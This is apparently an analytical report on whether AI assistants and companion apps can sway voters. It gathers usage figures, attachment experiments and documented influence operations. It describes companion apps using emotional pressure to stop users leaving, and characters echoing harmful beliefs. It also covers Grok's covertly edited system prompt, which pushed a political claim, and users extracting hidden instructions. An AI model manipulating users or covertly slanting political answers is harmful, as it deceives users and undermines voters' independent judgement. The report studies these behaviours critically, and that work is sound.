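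Rival campaigns would also find it hard to respond. Campaigns can see and answer their opponents' advertisements, which is one reason the effects of campaigning tend to cancel out. They cannot answer an argument made in a private conversation they do not know about. A second AI company could favor the other side, but voters would be no better protected if the outcome depended on which company had more users in Georgia.

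## How often people bring politics to AI assistants

A slanted assistant can influence someone's vote only if politics comes up, and most conversations are about something else. AI companies can measure how often it does by counting conversations in their records, while pollsters can ask people what they use chatbots for. Elections accounted for about one in 200 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, but about one in 12 American adults was using a chatbot to find information about that year's midterms.

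### Claude conversations before and during the midterms

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which uses software that sorts private conversations and releases only totals. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes academic research and help with government services. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, which is imprecise because it represents roughly 25 conversations in a sample of this size.

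In August 2026 the newsletter Free Systems published *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, using data Anthropic had released for April and May. Politics was the main topic of about 0.5% of US conversations, which put it 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The gap between this figure and 5.75% is probably mostly due to different definitions. For example, a student's request for help with an essay on housing policy touches on politics, but its main topic is homework.

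The broad figure is close to one that Facebook executives used to cite, that only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds was political. People kept arguing about Facebook's influence anyway, because a small share of an enormous total can still reach many people. A conversation also takes more attention than scrolling past a post.

People mostly wanted information. In the Free Systems analysis, nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, while only 3% produced advice or a recommendation.

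Elections raise interest in politics. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The political share of Claude use rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the first group and barely changed in the second, which suggests that a primary raises it by about 20%. Because eight states is a small sample, Free Systems repeated the comparison for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics did, and a topic would rank that high by chance about once in 70 tries. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches for primaries in those states had already risen in April, when some people were probably asking Claude about them too.

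The general election had a much bigger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the share in late September. Some of these conversations were presumably about the results and came too late to change anyone's vote.

It is harder to say whether political use has grown since the previous election. Anthropic put election-related use at under 0.5% for most of 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential vote, but those figures covered all its products, including those that businesses build on. More people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election, so the number of political conversations has probably risen even if their share has not.

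### Surveys of voters and news readers

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 Americans in mid-October, 8% of adults, or about one in 12, said they were using chatbots to get information about the 2026 election (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, and the share among those users was 15% (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information.

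Of those who used chatbots for election information, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on issues, and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Only 427 people answered these questions, so the percentages for this group have a margin of error of nearly six points.

Broader questions produce higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. Someone who once asked how a bill becomes law would count toward that 44% but not toward Pew's 8%. In the same survey, 63% were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Surveys may undercount the practice if some people find it embarrassing.

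*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of voters surveyed before the midterms expected to seek election information from chatbots. This is almost twice Pew's figure, but it covers voters rather than all adults, and they may not have done what they expected to do. These voters were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, groups that have recently been among the easiest to persuade. The article concludes that AI-generated information could decide close races. That would require the answers to favour one side, since errors that favoured both sides equally would largely cancel out.

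More people use chatbots for news than for election research. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and the share who never did fell from 75% to 65% (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that an average of 10% of people across the countries surveyed used chatbots for news each week, and that 14% did in South Korea, double the level of the year before (cited in Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, an article on a Korean news site).

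### From conversations to people

The records and surveys differ mainly because companies count conversations, while pollsters count people. A programmer might open 40 conversations in a day and use one of them to ask about a ballot measure. The company would record one political conversation out of 40, but a survey would count the programmer as someone who used a chatbot for election information.

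A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose each conversation has the same 0.51% chance of being about elections, whoever starts it and whenever. For a person who has 100 conversations, the chance that none of them is about elections is 0.9949 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40

So a share that looks negligible could mean that two in five of these users discuss an election. The chance of a user doing so would be about 5% with ten conversations and 92% with 500.

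Real conversations are not spread this evenly. Some people follow politics closely and others avoid it, and a person filling in a long ballot may start a new conversation for each race. Conversations about elections also cluster in time, as the tenfold rise by Election Day shows. People also differ in how much they use chatbots. In February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use them, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 4% used them almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

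The more that conversations about elections are concentrated among certain users, the fewer people have them. In the table, the overall share of these conversations stays at 0.51% and every user has 100 conversations, but the number of users who ever discuss elections varies.

| Users who ever bring up elections | Chance that such a user does so at least once in 100 conversations | Share of all users who do so |
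|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40% | 40% |
| A quarter | 87% | 22% |
| A tenth | 99% | 10% |

Pew's figure of 15% of chatbot users falls between the bottom two rows. If 15% of Claude users with 100 conversations each discussed the election, those users would have averaged 3.4 conversations about it. The match is only suggestive, because Pew asked about all chatbots and the whole election, while Anthropic's figure covers one product in one week.

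The figures for voting advice are harder to reconcile. Pew's results imply that about 6% of chatbot users wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If 0.01% of conversations contained such a request, and these requests were spread evenly across users, a person would need about 620 conversations to have a 6% chance of making one. That is about two a day from January to mid-October. Some people use chatbots that much, but many do not.

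Differences in wording probably account for much of the remaining gap. Someone who asks what to look for in a judge hasn't asked whom to vote for, but does want help with choosing, which fits Pew's question. Both kinds of request may also have become more common after late September, as people received their ballots.

### Whether assistants replace social media or search

For most people, assistants have not replaced other sources of news. Haner reports that only 1% of Americans prefer to get their news from chatbots. *Few Americans Turn to AI Chatbots for News* (Fourreau, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 Pew survey, people most often turned to a preferred news organisation to find out more about a breaking story, with 36% choosing this option. In Luettgau and colleagues' British survey, social media was also well ahead of chatbots as a source of political information.

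Many people seem to use assistants alongside these sources. The 71% in Pew's October survey who checked claims with a chatbot had first come across them elsewhere. A false post on social media could therefore lead someone to ask an assistant about it, and the assistant might correct the post or, if it had picked up the same falsehood from a planted source, appear to confirm it.

*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, about five times the share who get news from chatbots that often. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw a summary in March 2025 were less likely to visit other websites than people who did not. AI-written text is replacing some of the pages that people used to read when they searched. A planted source that gets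 into these summaries could reach people who have never used a chatbot.

These figures can't show whether people who start using an assistant spend less time on social media. To find out, researchers would have to track the same people's use of both over several months, or give an assistant to a randomly chosen group and see what they did less of. Even if social media use fell as chatbots grew, that would be weak evidence, since people might have cut back for other reasons.

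### Why a count of topics does not measure influence

Conversation records and surveys can show what people asked AI assistants about, but not whether an answer changed anyone's mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who was torn over the mayoral primary and wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. She asked Claude for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. A company could count this as one conversation about voting, but nobody can know how she would have voted without it.

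Few requests are for recommendations, but a slanted assistant could also influence voters who ask only for information. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts and evidence, which is what most voters ask for. If someone asks where two candidates stand on housing, a slanted assistant can choose which facts to include.

Stories like those in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) may be most representative of obscure contests. Anthropic found that requests for help comparing the options or making a choice were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for better-known contests. Voters often know little about the obscure contests and have few other sources of information. They may also be easier to persuade on them, as the experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure suggested.

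Suppose a judge wins an election by 500 votes out of 50,000, and 3% of the voters, or 1,500 people, asked the same assistant for help choosing. A slanted assistant would have to switch 251 of them, about one in six, to reverse the result. That is a lot to expect from one answer, though it is far more plausible for a little-known judge than for a presidential candidate. If the 1,500 people used several assistants and only one was slanted, it would have to switch a larger share of its users.

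### Assistants without published figures

The best records cover Claude's users, who are a small part of the public. In three surveys that the research organisation Epoch AI ran with the pollster Ipsos in March and April 2026, between 3% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the previous week. These users may also be unusual. According to the Free Systems analysis, more than 18% of US conversations were about business operations, homework, promotional writing or starting a business. People who use another assistant mainly for casual questions could bring up politics more or less often.

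OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for ChatGPT, which has many more users. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the questions people ask, such as how to register, where to vote and what the official results are, but does not report how common they are. Google has published a report on how people use Gemini, but Free Systems found its categories too broad to separate political uses from others.

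The published figures depend on what a company decides to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often design analyses around their own questions rather than those outside researchers would ask. A total for "elections or voting" does not show which candidates people asked about, which sources the assistant used or whether its answers changed from week to week.

Companion apps may have a different mix of conversations, and companies have no records of conversations with downloaded models. Pollsters can reach users of all these products, but respondents can report only what they remember asking, and someone who received a subtly slanted answer would have no reason to mention it.

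## Companion apps as a channel of influence

People usually open an assistant to get something done, but they return to a companion app to talk to a character. The character has a name and a personality, and it often remembers what they told it before. They may talk to it about their family, health or love life. This could help an influence operation, because a character can express political opinions without seeming out of place, and an operator could learn what worries users from what they confide.

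Companion apps also differ from assistants as businesses. Both need loyal customers, but companion apps sell the relationship itself. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertisements, all of which bring in more when users stay longer.

Users create the characters on Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) puts the number of characters at more than 10 million, including therapists, trip planners and simulations of public figures. The platform also sends users emails from new characters to start conversations. An operator could therefore publish a character there without building an app or buying advertisements, although the company could still see the conversations.

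### How many people use AI as a companion

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. Medium was the most common rating in most countries. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

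People can use AI as a companion without using a companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily. Of those who had, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and just 5% had used a product designed for companionship, which is under 2% of all the adults surveyed. Among adults, general-purpose assistants may therefore be the bigger channel even for influence through companionship.

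American children seem to use companions more, but the figures depend heavily on the question asked. Nearly three-quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and half used them regularly, according to *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children and media. Its newer survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered AI use in general among 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about one in eleven young AI users, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Only 35% of all the children surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

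Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of 9-year-olds had already tried one. Most of these children are years away from voting, so they are of little use to a campaign with an election next month, but they might interest an operator hoping to shape attitudes over a decade.

### Whether attachment makes people easier to influence

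Four recent studies examine how people become attached to chatbots and how that attachment affects them, but none measured political attitudes. They can show whether people come to rely on a chatbot or stay with it longer, either of which might make political persuasion easier.

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on attachment. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with friendly, relationship-seeking replies. Adding this pattern while the model ran made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. The researchers made five versions with different amounts of the pattern. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy.

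People who used the warmer versions felt more understood than those who used the colder ones, by 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points. They also relied on the AI more, by about 3 points. Reliance is the outcome closest to influence, because it included acting on the AI's advice and using information it supplied. But reliance varied more with topic than with warmth. It was almost 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy, so trust built in personal conversations may not carry over to conversations about policy.

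People's attachment was highest with a version somewhat warmer than the typical 2025 model and lower when the AI was more effusive. People also found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks went on. Over the month of conversations, the added warmth had no detectable benefit for well-being.

The experiment did change one general belief. After four weeks, people with the warmer versions were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Repeated contact can evidently shift a belief that one conversation does not. But a chatbot that talks about its feelings gives users a reason to think it has some, while its friendliness gives them no comparable reason to support a policy.

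Memory, the other feature that sets companions apart, has had surprisingly weak effects. It made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The Google DeepMind researchers analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire for another, and neither for the rest.

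All three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to take its advice. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer. On the first day, both personalised groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take advice than the third group, perhaps because the instructions to personalise made the chatbot seem presumptuous. In a separate task, the AI suggested impossible uses for a household object, and people with personalised chatbots accepted no more of these than the others did.

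By the fifth day, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. That comfort would help someone running an influence operation. But the experiment lasted only five days, which is short for a relationship. Everyone in it also talked to an AI, so we cannot separate the effect of regular contact from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

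### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed real users for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked users about their well-being, how much they confided in chatbots, and whether they still used them and how intensively.

About three-quarters of those who answered the second survey were still users. Among these 331 people, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy use at the start predicted more companionship use and more confiding a year later. Some people seem to start using chatbots for entertainment or out of curiosity and form a relationship later, so an operator would not have to find people who were already looking for one.

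The heaviest users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time that way had slightly lower well-being. This agrees with the experiment in which people felt less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants. But it is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign people to use Character.AI and measured in-person contact only once. Lonely people may use companions more, and Gallup could not tell which came first either.

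The study had serious attrition, losing 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and happier people were less likely to return. To adjust for this, Zhang and colleagues used each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, but this cannot correct for differences they didn't measure. The panel was most likely to lose people who spend hours a day with a character, whom an influence operation would most want to reach.

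### Emotional pressure when users try to leave

De Freitas and colleagues studied a cruder kind of influence, the use of emotional pressure to keep a user from leaving. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with a companion for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used this tactic, and the rate ranged from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, which shows that a companion app can be built without it.

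The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
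| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The reply that was best at keeping people in the conversation made them curious, and it was also the one they minded least. The others mostly provoked anger and short, corrective answers. None kept people by making the conversation more enjoyable, and guilt had no detectable effect.

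This result is encouraging for a political operator in one respect, since a companion can change what people do without annoying them. But the result has little to do with attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Ten extra minutes is too little time to form a friendship, so the effect could still be stronger in a long relationship, but the best evidence of companions manipulating people comes from users who had only just met them. Staying in a chat for another minute and a half is also a much smaller concession than changing a vote.

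### Why an operator might want the channel

Companion apps probably appeal to influence operators most because a companion can agree with people. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers had nine invented users talk to Character.AI in 25 scenarios and judged 36% of its replies harmful. Harmful replies were most common when the character supported or echoed a user's dangerous plan or harmful belief. A companion that agrees with a user's political grievance could strengthen it in the same way, without any skilful argument.

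Influence through companion apps would be hard to defend against, since warnings did little to reduce the influence of a flattering chatbot. The petition experiments suggest that a companion app with a record of a user's grievances might do more to get a sympathiser to a protest than to convert an opponent. Nobody has tested this with people who are attached to the chatbot.

Another advantage of companion apps is that they can start a conversation, or bring up the news as a friend would, whereas the assistant that Velez and colleagues built had to wait for users to raise a related subject. A user who sees few other people may also have nobody to check the app's claims with.

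Influence campaigns normally spend money on each person they reach, but users of companion apps pay subscriptions. An operator that owned a successful app could use that revenue to fund the operation and pass it off as an ordinary business.

### Why it might fail

The difficulty for an operator is getting a successful app. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users worldwide and more than 10 million characters, or roughly two users per character. Popular characters presumably take most of the traffic, so a new one made for a political purpose could easily attract almost no users. An operator could avoid this problem by buying or secretly influencing an established app, but doing so takes far more money or access than publishing a character.

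Even a popular app would reach few voters in any one place. Suppose that 100,000 Georgia voters had used the same companion app in 2020, a generous assumption. To reverse Biden's margin of 11,779 votes, the app would have had to switch 5,890 of its users' votes, or almost 6%. The covert assistant switched about 1% of hypothetical votes on basic income. Users' attachment to the app would have to make covert persuasion about six times as effective, and on a choice that people hold to much more firmly.

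Companions may also be badly suited to argument. Chatbots have been most persuasive when they wrote long replies full of facts. A companion that talks like a friend normally writes short messages, and lecturing on trade policy would spoil the friendly conversation its users want. It could persuade through loyalty or repetition instead, but there is much less evidence that those methods work.

Users also notice when a companion changes. De Freitas and colleagues describe users reacting with something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. A character that suddenly developed views on a Senate race might seem broken to its users, who could complain or leave. A slow change, or a character that had been political from the start, would be less noticeable.

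Companion apps look like a poor way to swing a general election and a more plausible way to influence a small number of chosen people over a long time. This judgement is based on the size of the audience and on experiments with other kinds of chatbot, because the central question is still open: whether users who are attached to a companion are easier to persuade about politics.

### How an operation might come to light

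None of the four attachment studies looked for an influence operation, so they don't show whether anyone has run one through a companion app. Even if no case were on record, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A test like De Freitas and colleagues' could catch a character that pushed politics on everyone within a few messages, but it would miss one that waited for months or raised politics only with users who had confided a particular grievance.

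Users sometimes expose a companion's behaviour themselves. After the goodbye experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others compared their chatbots to possessive former partners. But the chatbot's replies were blatant, and the people who saw them were adults. Common Sense Media found that 53% of children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot had not told a trusted adult. They would have even less reason to mention a political remark from a character they liked. The company could search its own records for such remarks, but this would not be a safeguard if the company had ordered them.

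## Influence operations and steered chatbots on record

Case reports show what influence operators have tried, but only when someone caught them. Most of the operations that companies and journalists exposed in 2026 used AI to produce material for social media, websites and news outlets. There are far fewer known cases of someone steering what a chatbot told its own users.

### Comments about data centres and tariffs

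OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills. For example, its users asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's rising prices, based on a genuine article in a regional newspaper. Fake accounts on X then posted such material alongside links to real news. OpenAI believes the users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

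The second group made cartoons and comments criticising US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Other fake accounts on X repeatedly amplified the group's posts and also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been exposed. OpenAI's models had not written the false claims, so the company linked the two sets of accounts through their public behaviour.

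Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI benefits if people associate criticism of data centres or of the company with China, because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. But its report calls the debate about data centres legitimate and does not suggest that the campaign shifted public opinion.

### A false institute and a think-tank with real staff

Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote a more elaborate deception, the International Burke Institute. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The website also listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations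 who had never agreed to appear, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

ChatGPT played only a small part in this operation. The operators used it for promotional posts, replies to Substack users and logos, but not for the articles or country reports. OpenAI traced the posts back to the website. Most posts had few views, although Telegram channels connected to the operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

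Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, reached further. In one, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented leader, Mia Clark, and recruited local people to do the research. These employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians and produced much of the centre's published material, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

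The same operators also spread forgeries. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

In Peru, the operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

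The other October operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of these articles, including at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor.

### What the reach ratings measure

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far material spreads. A Category One operation stays on one platform and reaches almost nobody beyond its own accounts. In Category Three, an operation reaches real users on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media pick it up. In Category Five, a prominent person amplifies it, and in Category Six, it leads to a change in policy or a risk of violence.

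| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, probably from China (June) | Comments, cartoons and work reports | Little or no engagement on X | One |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia (August) | Promotional posts and replies | Few views, but some Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Invented journalists, from Iran (October) | Pitching and polishing articles | Almost 100 published articles, many with little response from readers | Four |
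| Social Research Center and related forgeries, from Russia (October) | Reports to superiors | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | Five |

Tadepalli's claim that covert operations using ChatGPT have found almost no audience therefore fits the June cases much better than the October ones. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI has tracked rate above a one or two.

A high rating is evidence that a story spread, not that it persuaded anyone. The Polish politician's response shows that a Russian deception in Peru reached European politics, but it doesn't show that the deception changed anyone's mind. An official denial of a story also counts as evidence that it spread, even though the denial may stop people from believing it.

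The scale works poorly for private conversations, which leave no posts to count. A campaign that slanted an assistant's answers could mislead many people and still have no rating.

In an October 2026 assessment, DiResta writes that AI can improve how influence operations produce material, but that its effect on opinion remains in question. The examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine and a former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles.

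The case reports support the conclusion about production. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which the operators would have struggled to do a few years ago. None of the reports measured readers' beliefs before and after exposure, so they don't show whether the operations changed opinions.

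### Fake accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026, Frenkel and colleagues reported that campaigns from Iran, China and groups in Israel had used downloaded Chinese models to power agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened fake social media accounts and filled them with political posts, with very little human involvement.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. They posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a shortened reprint of the article.

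Much of this account comes from unnamed officials and researchers, who described the campaigns as crude. A US official said that IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for defensive research. Posting on both sides would fit either a test of the technology or an attempt to inflame the argument.

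So far, campaigns do not generally seem to be getting much larger, although agents could make them so. The contractor Two Six Technologies found that the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts it studied on X halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. The company's *More sophistication, less slop* concludes that operators are probably using AI to write better posts, not to write more of them or create new accounts.

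That analysis covers only accounts the company had identified as inauthentic. If AI made some accounts convincing enough to pass as real people, the count would omit their posts, and better disguise could explain part of the apparent fall. Very large networks also still exist. X recently took down one with 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix.

### Grok and "white genocide"

The best-known case of a steered chatbot involves Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies in public threads on X when people tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. A South African court had called that claim imaginary earlier that year.

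Users noticed within hours, because the replies were public and obviously off topic. They shared screenshots and tried the chatbot themselves. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true and got an answer about white genocide. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim, but this was weak evidence of such an instruction because chatbots can make up explanations for their own behaviour.

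The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's account on X, instructing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

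Nobody measured whether the replies influenced anyone. But the episode shows that one person inside an AI company who can edit a chatbot's instructions can change what it tells a very large number of people within hours. The chatbot can therefore spread a political message without the company planning a campaign.

The edit to Grok was easy to detect because it affected replies on unrelated topics. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok would not have given strange replies to questions about baseball. Three months earlier, users had found a narrower instruction in Grok's system prompt, which told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. They found it only because Grok would reveal its instructions when asked. xAI said an employee had made that change without approval.

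In a private chat, each user would have seen only their own odd answer and might have taken it for an ordinary error. To see the pattern, someone would have had to post a screenshot and find others with the same experience. Users would probably still have discovered the baseball replies this way, but they might not have noticed a slight slant in answers about a candidate, because each answer would look reasonable by itself.

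Later changes to Grok's prompts were easier to check because xAI had published them. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, outsiders could see that xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and then see the company delete that line. However, outsiders cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, and a company could slant its assistant through training instead.

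### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Some candidates in the 2026 midterms openly used chatbots to hold private conversations with voters. According to CBS News, campaigns give a language model approved material, instruct it in how to engage voters and have it text with them. Such a system can handle thousands of conversations a day, far more than staff and volunteers could.

One of the candidates, Ace Parsi, was a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. Parsi told CBS News that using AI to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign, but that it offered another way to make people feel heard.

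A campaign that texts with people is not running an influence operation if its messages make clear which campaign sent them. But rival candidates cannot answer claims made in conversations they do not see, and ad archives do not cover text messages. The campaign also gets a record of what each person cares about, which it could use in later messages.

Outsiders can detect manipulation more easily here than with an assistant, because the campaign has to contact people who did not ask to hear from it, and any of them can show the messages to a journalist or an opponent. A campaign that told different voters contradictory things would risk exposure. But few people reply to these texts, and someone who enjoys the conversation may see no reason to report it.

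### What a provider can and cannot see

An AI company can closely observe operators who use its service. In the June cases, OpenAI could read the operators' prompts and the work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports described the operators' aims and how they hoped to build an audience on Facebook. In the Russian operation in Latin America, the reports also covered wages and hiring and firing decisions, which led OpenAI to conclude that the operators controlled the Social Research Center and were not just observing it.

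Operators exposed themselves in this way because they used ChatGPT the way office workers do. NPR reports that the Russians mostly had it write reports for their superiors, and that AI-generated forgeries were only a small part of their work. Linvill said they wanted a shortcut, and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

These reports are informative but not always truthful, because operators want to impress the people who pay them. OpenAI found that the Russians had claimed credit for events they had not caused, so it had to look for outside confirmation, such as the news story about the Peruvian school. Without such public evidence, it would have been hard to tell whether an operation had succeeded or an employee had exaggerated.

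OpenAI could count views, followers and published articles, but it could not see who read the material or whether they believed it. It also could not always tell who was behind an operation. The Iranian operation looked like a commercial service, but OpenAI could not identify the company or its client.

Operators who run downloaded models avoid even this scrutiny, because they leave no record with any provider. A strategy document that OpenAI described in February 2026 shows that Chinese operators already favoured locally run Chinese models. OpenAI does not know why the groups it caught in June used ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's reports may therefore overrepresent careless or less well-equipped operators.

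Providers also investigate their users much more readily than themselves. OpenAI's threat reports describe people who broke its rules, and such a report would not include a slant that a company's own managers introduced deliberately. xAI explained its edit only after users had publicized it widely. A long list of exposed foreign operations is therefore not evidence that the assistants themselves are neutral.

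### Whether operators prefer public audiences

Nearly all the documented operations targeted the public, and none ran through a companion app. This could reflect what operators want or only where investigators can look. The platforms that removed fake accounts could detect activity only on their own services, and journalists could report only what sources told them or what appeared in public.

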